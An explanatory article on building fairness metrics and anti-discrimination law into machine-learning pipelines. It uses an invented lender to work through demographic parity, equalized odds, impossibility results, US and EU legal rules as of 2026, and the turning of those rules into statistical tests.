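# Fairness-aware and policy-aware machine-learning pipelines: building legal and policy constraints into data, training and deployment

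## The stages of a learning pipeline and the common measures of fairness

In machine learning, developers build a predictive model by fitting it to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort applicants, advertisers to choose who sees an offer, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. The model is part of a pipeline, whose stages are collecting data, cleaning it, training models, choosing one, setting the rule that turns its predictions into decisions, using it, and monitoring the results. In a fairness-aware pipeline, the builders measure how decisions affect different groups of people and limit the differences. In a policy-aware pipeline, they also build in legal or internal rules about which data the organisation may use and for what purposes.

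Much of the pressure to make models fair comes from anti-discrimination law, which restricts unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex or age (protected attributes). US law covers both disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of such an attribute, and disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice burdens one group more than others without adequate justification. Lenders have been subject to these rules for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, describes lenders' compliance programmes as probably the longest-running case of algorithmic fairness in practice.

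Deleting the protected attribute from the data doesn't make a pipeline fair, because other variables can reveal it, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A postcode, for instance, can be a proxy for race. Finding out how a pipeline treats two groups requires comparing its decisions for each group.

### One lender, stage by stage

An invented lender serves as the example from here on. Three thousand people apply for a loan, 2,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who would repay if they got the loan, is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. Lower incomes or a history of exclusion from credit might explain the gap, but the cause does not affect the arithmetic below.

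The important choices begin before anyone works with data. Executives decide whether to use a model. Managers, business analysts and data scientists then turn a goal, such as "lend to good customers", into a target that a computer can predict.

That second step is harder than it sounds. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. A project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The teams first defined a good lead as one that a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their approval decisions. Market research had shown that a credit score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the teams instead tried to predict whether a person's score was above 500. The company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, some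 of which straddled 500. In the range around the cut-off, the models did barely better than chance, and the project stopped.

The available data had determined the target, and Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely weigh ethical considerations explicitly when choosing it. They should, because the target can create a disparity by itself. It may be correlated with group membership or recorded less accurately for one group. If the invented lender predicts "ever missed a payment" instead of "failed to repay the loan", a group with irregular wages will appear less likely to repay than it is.

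Data engineers, and whoever signs the contracts for purchased data, decide which records to include. The lender's records reflect the choices of its past loan officers, because it knows how a loan turned out only for the people they approved. Collecting more data may or may not help, as two hypothetical cases in Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) show. In the first, an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. In the second, her colleague collects more records of women for a hiring model that marks them down, but the model doesn't improve because the problem lies in the human ratings it learns from.

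Data scientists can change group differences without noticing when they clean data. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) surveys evidence that dropping incomplete rows instead of filling in missing values can change fairness results considerably, and that two ways of filling in those values can give nearly the same overall accuracy but different accuracy gaps between groups. At US lenders, the compliance team usually has a say in which variables models use. A former regulator told Black and colleagues in the 2026 interviews that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and bar the red ones from models.

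The modellers then choose the type of model, the error that training minimises, and settings such as the penalty on complexity. Testers compare the candidate models on data that the modellers held back. At the lenders in the 2026 study, the staff responsible for predictive performance and those responsible for fair lending argue over how much performance to give up for a smaller gap, and business executives make the final decision.

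A model usually produces a score, so someone must set the cut-off above which the lender approves an application. At this lender, a credit manager sets it. Once the system is in use, loan officers may override its decisions, and a monitoring team may or may not check whether its behaviour drifts. It is unclear whether human discretion narrows or widens gaps between groups. The 2023 survey by Black and colleagues cites experiments in which online workers made an algorithm's decisions less accurate and added racial bias of their own, but also studies of child-welfare hotlines in which staff discretion reduced the disparity between Black and white children.

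Researchers have studied the stages of the pipeline very unevenly. Of the roughly 1,000 fairness papers in the same survey, about 300 dealt with an identifiable stage, and those focused heavily on modelling.

### The measures, computed for the lender

Suppose the finished system approves 1,125 applicants in group A, of whom 900 repay, and 375 in group B, of whom 300 repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
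|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 1,200 | 400 |
| Would default | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 1,125 | 375 |
| Approved and repay | 900 | 300 |
| Approved and default | 225 | 75 |
| Selection rate (approved ÷ applicants) | 56.25% | 37.5% |
| True positive rate (approved repayers ÷ all repayers) | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate (approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters) | 28.1% | 12.5% |
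| Precision (approved repayers ÷ all approved) | 80% | 80% |

A real lender could not fill in this whole table, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It knows its selection rates immediately and its precision once the loans have ended, but it has to estimate both error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) observes that missing outcomes are one reason many studies check only selection rates.

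Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for "approved", $Y=1$ for "would repay" and $G$ for the group. **Demographic parity** (or statistical parity) means equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The lender fails it because its selection rates for the two groups are 56.25% and 37.5%. Practitioners often express the gap as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Here the ratio is 37.5 / 56.25 = 0.667. The usual benchmark is 0.8, which comes from the "four-fifths rule" of US employment-discrimination enforcement. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), this benchmark has since become a general convention in fairness research.

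**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The lender meets half of this requirement. Applicants who would repay have a 75% chance of approval in either group, which satisfies a weaker condition that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. But among applicants who would default, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be approved as those in group B.

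**Equal precision** (predictive parity in much of the literature) means that an approval is equally trustworthy in both groups:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

The lender satisfies it, at 80%. Calibration within groups is a similar measure for scores. It means, for example, that among applicants to whom the model gives a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% repay in both A and B.

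All of these measures compare group averages, which can hide differences in how individuals are treated. A lender could reach demographic parity while choosing applicants carefully in group A and at random in group B. In response to such objections, *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed **individual fairness**, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Its version assigns every pair of applicants a distance from 0 to 1 that expresses how different they are for the purpose at hand. Their chances of approval may differ by no more than that distance, so two people at distance 0.05 may differ by at most five percentage points. The difficulty is deciding who sets the distance. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, with the distance made public and open to revision.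 Hardt and colleagues replied that a suitable distance can be hard to find in practice. Group measures dominate the rest of the field largely because anyone with the counts can compute them.

### Why the measures conflict

The lender has equal precision and equal true positive rates, and its false positive rates are far apart. No amount of care could have closed that gap while keeping the other two equal. To see why, write $p$ for a group's base rate and $N$ for its number of applicants. The lender approves $TPR \times p \times N$ people who repay. If its precision is $PPV$, then for every approved repayer it also approves $(1-PPV)/PPV$ defaulters (at 80% precision, one for every four). Dividing the approved defaulters by all defaulters, of whom there are $(1-p)N$, gives

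$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

The false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 28.1% for group A and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 12.5% for group B. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from $p/(1-p)$, which the lender does not control. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) introduced the formula. When those two factors are equal across groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the lender never approves a defaulter, which makes both rates zero. Approving no repayers would also make both rates zero, but it would have no practical use.

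Suppose the lender still enforces equalized odds and raises group B's false positive rate to 28.1%. It must then approve about 94 more people in B who will default. Precision in B drops from 80% to 64%, and the impact ratio rises to 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold. But the 94 additional borrowers probably don't benefit from loans they cannot repay.

Even then, the selection rates are unequal, at 56.25% and 46.9%. Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is $(p_A - p_B)(TPR - FPR)$, here 0.2 × 0.469, or 9.4 percentage points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which would make the model useless for predicting repayment.

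Demographic parity and equal precision can coexist for a single yes-or-no decision. The lender could approve only 750 people in group A, picked at random from its 1,125, and 600 of the 750 would repay. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 37.5% and a precision of 80%. But half of A's good borrowers would be rejected, compared with a quarter of B's. Rejection would also predict default less reliably in group A, where 48% of rejected applicants would have repaid, compared with 16% in group B.

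Because of that last discrepancy, theorems about whole scores are stricter than the precision formula. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) consider three properties of a score: it has the same distribution in both groups, it has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and each of its values means the same thing in both groups. They prove that if base rates differ, no useful score except a perfect one can have more than one of these properties.

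The general problem is old; researchers on educational and employment tests ran into it in the 1960s and 1970s. It came back in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants reoffended and 39% of white defendants did, and with base rates that far apart Northpointe's kind of fairness guarantees an imbalance of the kind ProPublica reported. (For COMPAS a false positive is a harm to the person. For the lender it is a loan to someone who defaults, so who has cause to complain about an unequal rate depends on the application.)

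*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved the matching result for scores at about the same time. A score can be calibrated within each group and also have the same average for repayers in both groups, and the same average for defaulters in both groups, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. If these conditions are met only approximately, the case must still be close to one of those two exceptions, and it must come closer as the tolerances shrink towards zero. The theorem applies whether a loan officer or a model assigns the scores.

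Matsui Smola and Smola show that whenever two groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, a model can pass any finite list of fairness criteria, however long, and still violate another. But their theorem counts every statistical difference between the groups as a possible criterion, so the violated criterion may be one that nobody would defend as a matter of fairness. The older results matter more to practitioners because each of the conflicting measures has advocates.

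The theorems take base rates as given, so in theory a decision-maker could also avoid the conflict by changing those rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people's conduct as responding to what they stand to gain or lose from the decision, which allows the decision-maker to bring the groups' base rates together. But if good conduct is harder throughout one group, equal error rates and equal precision are compatible only when the stakes differ by group. For the lender, that would presumably mean different loan terms for A and B, which looks very much like disparate treatment.

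So the lender has to choose which measure to constrain, and then where in the pipeline to act. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) follows the usual division into three points of intervention. Before training (pre-processing), the builders change the data, for example by giving some records more weight. During training (in-processing), they add a fairness constraint, a limit on a measured group difference, to the learning algorithm. After training (post-processing), they adjust the model's scores or cut-offs without changing the model. For this they may need to use each applicant's protected attribute at the time of decision, and Calegari, Castañé and colleagues warn in *Assessing and Enforcing Fairness in the AI Lifecycle* that the law may not allow that.

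## What the law requires and how it becomes a testable requirement

The measure the lender should constrain depends partly on which law governs the decision. In the United States, that law shifted considerably during 2026 as federal agencies withdrew from disparate impact. The statutes and Supreme Court decisions behind the doctrine mostly still stand, though, and some states enforce stricter versions of their own, so a builder can't rely on a single source for the requirement.

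### The US doctrine

The rule against disparate treatment is the easier one to state. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has a shorter list for employers: race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A lender that marked applicants down for their race, or deliberately used postcode as a proxy for race, would break ECOA regardless of its approval rates.

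The disparate-impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had little to do with job performance. Although the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it held that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives.

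Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has three steps. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparate impact. Congress did not define job-relatedness or business necessity, the two terms a builder would most want to quantify.

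The Supreme Court has since held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and the statute on age discrimination at work allow the same kind of liability. It has never decided whether ECOA does. That question mattered little to lenders for nearly fifty years because Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, contained an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*.

### The federal withdrawal of 2026

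In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they could. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes Regulation B, removed the effects test from it, effective 21 July 2026. The CFPB reasoned in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Supreme Court looks for wording about effects in each statute, that ECOA has none, and that the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied entirely on legislative history.

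That history is fairly direct, however. A 1976 Senate report described courts and agencies as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. The legal dispute is therefore about how much a committee's stated intention counts when the statute does not address the issue. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the Bureau acknowledged most commenters opposed the change.

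The same rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. It also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Creditors may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, according to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court to overturn all three changes. Their lawyers, quoted by Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, argue that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in AI-based products, and that the Bureau has given up a tool for catching it. The suit is the second challenge to the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

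For employers, the larger event was *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion dated 9 June which concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, addressed the opinion to the chair of the EEOC, which enforces Title VII.

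The Office argues that because nearly every hiring practice falls harder on some group than on another, an employer that can be liable for the effect alone is safest watching the racial totals and adjusting them. It adds that the Constitution does not let the government push employers into racial discrimination that the government could not practise itself. The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had outperformed others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that it would have lost that suit.

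The Office prescribes three corrections. First, an employer needs to show only that its practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. Second, a claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, rather than outside factors or other practices. Third, the claimant's alternative must be as effective as the employer's practice, taking cost into account, and the claim fails if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

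The demands about causation and alternatives are mostly stricter versions of burdens that claimants already carried. The main change is the presumption of job-relatedness. The 1991 statute requires the employer to demonstrate that its practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour removes most of that burden. Former EEOC leaders made this objection on 1 July, in a statement summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance; Former Agency Leaders Call DOJ's Disparate Impact Opinion* (2026). They also objected that the Office offers no evidence that employers make race-based decisions under this pressure, and that it relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. *Ricci* does give the Office one real example of an employer reacting as it fears, but the employer lost that case, so the law already provided a remedy.

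The Justice Department says the opinion frees businesses to hire on performance. The former officials expect it to encourage employers to use AI screening tools that nobody has checked against the requirements of the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, one of those officials, puts the older standard as a question to ask of any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

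The opinion guides federal agencies, but as Husch Blackwell's lawyers point out, it does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue. It also does not address age discrimination, and the Office accepts that statistics can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer that stopped measuring disparities altogether would take a risk even under the administration's reading of the law.

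The EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action at the end of June, and the published rule is dated 6 July (National Law Review, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers*, 2026). Later in July it proposed to end the workforce reports known as EEO-1 to EEO-6 (EEOC, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, on the grounds that they exceed its authority and effectively make companies decide by race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). On 28 October the EEOC voted two to one to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records, with Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal dissenting (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

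The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, are the most important document for measurement and are still in effect. They are the source of the four-fifths rule. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the agency had published no final rule by early December. The National Law Review notes that, according to the EEOC, its rescission would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

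### What the states still enforce

In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* in reply. The guidance is based on the principle that a president or an agency can't rewrite a statute by order or memorandum. The states also defend disparate impact on its merits, as a way to remove barriers that serve no purpose and to expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts only the second use. It would keep the doctrine to detect likely intent, whereas the states consider an unjustified effect wrong in itself.

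New Jersey has gone beyond guidance and adopted a disparate-impact rule, which took effect in late 2025. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to stop it. The association's lawyers call the rule "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). They argue that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices, and that federal law forbids such choices (reported in Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

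Whether they are right depends on what counts as race-conscious. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That would include a lender dropping a variable for every applicant because it widens a gap between groups, even if the variable adds nothing to prediction. Most people would distinguish this from giving group B a lower cut-off. Much of fairness-aware machine learning has roughly the purpose the Office describes, so a court that adopted its view would cast doubt on that work as well as on the New Jersey rule.

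California regulates automated decisions more specifically. Its Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems. They make an employer's anti-bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a case, and they require employers to keep the system's data for four years. Starting in January 2027, separate rules from the state's privacy agency require businesses that automate significant decisions, such as hiring and lending, to give notice and answer questions about the system's logic. Colorado passed a broader statute in 2024 that required reasonable care to protect against algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers postponed it in 2025 and kept revising it, so a lender there should check the current text before designing a system to comply with it.

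The invented lender therefore faces different rules for different activities. On its unsecured loans, the CFPB now recognises only disparate treatment. Disparate-impact liability still applies to its mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and it remains in many states' laws, which is why Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises creditors not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. When the lender hires staff, Title VII applies as the courts interpret it.

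### The European rules

EU law bans discrimination through a set of equality directives and sets out the duties of system builders separately. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers employment and goods and services, including loans, and a 2004 directive covers sex discrimination in goods and services. Both forbid indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Neither directive gives a percentage for how large the disadvantage must be. The EU directives cover age, religion and disability only in employment, though many member states go further.

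A 2018 Finnish case shows how the ban on direct discrimination applies to a scoring model. A company had refused a man credit on the basis of statistical factors, including his sex, mother tongue, age and where he lived. It had not looked at his own payment record, which was clean. A woman or a Swedish speaker with otherwise the same details would have got the loan. Finland's discrimination tribunal prohibited the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine, even though the factors might predict default across the population.

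The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used to score individuals' credit or select job applicants. Article 10 requires the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market, to use data sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The provider must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against any it finds. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, which the provider must declare in the instructions. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

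Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data once the system is in use. Article 26 places a narrower duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must monitor the system's operation and, where it controls the input data, keep that data relevant and representative. A lender that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in June 2026, moved the start for credit, hiring and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Builders would hope to find in those standards the detail missing from the Act, which has no threshold for representativeness or accuracy and no definition of bias. In *It's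 Complicated* (2025), an analysis of the Act from the perspective of algorithmic fairness, Kristof Meding finds that the duties on input data and on output monitoring are often inconsistent, and doubts that builders can compute everything the duties seem to require. The equality directives already apply in full.

### Turning a rule into a test

Suppose the lender's compliance team wants a requirement that software can check, starting with the first step of the US test, which is whether a practice falls more heavily on one group. The team has to make several choices, most of them legal, even though an engineer may implement them.

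It begins with whom the rule protects. The statute lists attributes, and the team has to turn them into groups. Title VII protects majorities as well as minorities, so the team should calculate a rate for every group and compare each with the highest, whichever group that is. Combinations such as race with sex multiply the comparisons. Five racial categories and two sexes make ten groups, and so nine comparisons with the top one. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 37%. (Whether the lender may hold the data needed for any of this is a separate legal question.)

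The team must then choose which decision to test. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, and argued that this final result made up for the disparity in the test. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the candidates who failed the test had already lost their chance at promotion. A lender with an automated pre-screen and a later credit model should therefore test each stage. It should also test the whole sequence, because impact ratios multiply. If the same group has the higher pass rate at both stages, ratios of 0.90 and 0.85 each meet the four-fifths benchmark, but the combined ratio of 0.765 does not.

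With a learned model, it is hard to say whether the "particular practice" is the whole model or the one variable that drives the gap. The 1991 statute lets a claimant treat a decision process as a single practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. A claimant has a decent argument that a model with hundreds of interacting variables meets that condition, though the Office of Legal Counsel's stricter view of causation weighs against it.

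This first step usually measures the selection rate, because a burden on applicants shows up there. For a decision about price, the team would compare average interest rates. The statute does not directly address the error rates in equalized odds, although they can help with the later argument about justification.

The comparison group is where the result can change completely. Take the lender's 3,000 applicants and divide them by how much debt they already have:

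| | Group A applicants | Group A approved | Group B applicants | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 1,450 | 1,015 (70%) | 350 | 245 (70%) |
| High debt | 550 | 110 (20%) | 650 | 130 (20%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,125 (56.25%) | 1,000 | 375 (37.5%) |

The impact ratio is 0.667 across all applicants but exactly 1 among applicants with similar debt. The overall ratio shows that the lender's practice burdens group B, and the ratios within each debt band show that debt accounts for the burden. The lender must then justify relying on debt. If the team tests only within debt bands, it assumes that this reliance is justified.

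### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

The four-fifths rule is the usual starting point for setting the tolerance. Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the lender would have to approve 450 people in group B, 75 more than it does.

The rule takes no account of sample size, so statisticians add a test of whether chance could explain the gap. Write $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ for the two selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ for the selection rate of everyone together. Then

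$$z = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

For the lender, $\hat p$ is 1,500 / 3,000 = 0.5. The denominator is 0.0194 and the gap is 0.1875, so $z$ is about 9.7. If both groups really had the same chance of approval, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time, and a value as large as 9.7 would almost never occur. US courts often use a similar threshold, which dates back to a 1977 Supreme Court remark about differences of "two or three standard deviations".

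If the lender were a branch with 80 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and it approved 45 and 15 of them, the selection rates and their ratio would be the same as before. But the denominator would grow to 0.0968, and $z$ would fall to 1.94, just below 1.96. One fewer approval in group B would raise $z$ to 2.2 and the branch would fail, so the result depends on a single applicant.

A confidence interval is more informative here than a pass or a fail. For the full lender, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.61 to 0.73, entirely below four-fifths. For the branch, the interval is 0.43 to 1.04. These data are compatible with a severe disparity and also with none, so "no significant difference" would be a poor summary, and it makes sense to collect more data. If next quarter's numbers are the same, the pooled $z$ will be 2.7.

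Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a national lender approves 50% of 200,000 applicants in one group and 49% of 100,000 in another, $z$ is 5.2 although the ratio of approval rates is 0.98. The Guidelines address both problems. A difference too small to fail the 0.8 threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Software usually implements the 0.8 threshold without these qualifications.

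The ratio also depends on which outcome the team counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which passes comfortably, but applicants in the second group are five times as likely to be refused.

With these choices made, the team could write something like this:

> Each quarter, the lender takes all completed applications for unsecured loans and divides each racial group's approval rate by the highest group's rate. The test fails for a group if this ratio is below 0.80 and $z$ is at least 1.96. For groups with fewer than 100 applicants, the lender pools the last four quarters. After a failure, the compliance team documents the business reason for the model and reviews alternatives before the next release.

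The last sentence covers the rest of the legal test, which can't be computed, so it refers to people and documents. The team should also decide what evidence to keep: the model version, the data, the date, and who approved the thresholds and why.

### What the numbers leave out

The 0.80 threshold in that requirement has a weaker legal basis than its wide use in software suggests. Credit law never adopted it, and a lender that meets it can still be liable. Even in employment law, it only helps decide whether to investigate further. A team that stops training a model once the ratio reaches 0.80 is treating a rule of thumb for opening an inquiry as the definition of compliance.

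No formula determines whether a gap is justified. The lender can show that 80% of the people it approves repay, against 53% of all applicants, so the model clearly serves a business purpose. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, that evidence would almost certainly be enough unless the claimant had an equally good alternative. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer with comparable evidence would have to do much more. The Office counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study showing that a test predicts performance, and it cites that count as proof of an unreasonable burden. But even the 34 items don't establish how much predictive power is needed to justify a gap of a given size, so someone has to weigh one against the other.

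In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell make the broadest case against automating this judgement. They reviewed the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and found no consistent rule for how large a disparity must be to be unlawful, who belongs in the comparison group or what evidence is enough. For instance, the court has asked whether a practice affects "considerably more" women than men without giving a figure. They think much of this vagueness is deliberate. It lets judges adapt the idea of equality to each case, and a developer who fixes a threshold in code takes that decision away from them.

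In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected only employees with two years' service from unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court thought that this did not, on its face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap might be enough to suggest discrimination if it persisted over a long period. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, so the rule would have passed the four-fifths test, even though women were 38% more likely than men to be excluded from protection.

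*CHEZ* (2015) required hardly any calculation. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six metres up in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and at normal height elsewhere. The Court considered the practice itself, the stigma attached to it, and the company's remarks about who tampers with meters. A monitoring system that tracked only approval rates would not record any of this evidence.

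Wachter and colleagues themselves raise a practical objection to relying on judges' intuition. People notice when a meter is six metres up but rarely notice that a model has offered them worse terms than someone else, so without statistics many cases would never reach a judge. They propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard statistic for courts to interpret. It compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals. Group B makes up 625 of the lender's 1,500 refusals, or 41.7%, and 375 of its 1,500 approvals, or 25%, so the disparity is 16.7 percentage points. The analyst then repeats the comparison within categories that might explain the disparity.

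Holli Sargeant and Måns Magnusson, in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2025), try to build more of the legal reasoning into the metric. Working from UK law, they argue that the standard metrics mix real differences between groups with the model's errors in estimating them. Their "conditional estimation parity" requires that, among loan applicants who are alike on legitimate factors, the model's estimates be no further off for one group than for another. If 40% of such applicants in group B would repay but the model estimates 35%, while its estimates for group A are right, the model fails the test, though a comparison of approval rates might miss the problem. The test is hard to apply because it needs the true chance of repayment, and a lender has no outcomes for the people it refused.

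Both proposals depend on a list of legitimate factors. In the debt table, conditioning on debt makes the disparity vanish, and a court might well accept debt as a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. In a segregated city, conditioning on postcode could also make the disparity vanish, but postcode may be a proxy for race. The arithmetic is the same for both factors, so before running the test, the lender needs a legal argument for the factors it chooses.

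## Enforcing written data and use policies by software

Many of the rules a lender must follow limit which data it may use and for what purpose, regardless of its approval rates. One such rule is "postcode may not be used to price credit". A hospital might have a similar rule, such as "health data only for care". The engineers who build a model may never read the documents that contain these rules. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026) examined 45 open-source projects in areas that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk and found that 25 had potentially broken the terms of use of a model they relied on.

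In *An End-To-End Machine Learning Pipeline That Ensures Fairness Policies*, Shaikh, Varshney and colleagues (2017) proposed software to close this gap. Their system would read a policy document, turn each rule into a structured record, and match the terms in it to columns in the data. It would then compare the columns a model uses with the rules, alert the user to violations, and log every action in storage that nobody can alter. If the model's inputs were unknown, the system would assume that the model used every column. If the data were also free text, a person would have to list what the model extracts from it.

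The proposal was an architecture without test results, and one of its examples shows how hard the reading step is. The system would extract gender as a sensitive field from a sentence in *Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about the COMPAS risk score. But that sentence only states the question of whether considering gender violates due process, and the court went on to allow it.

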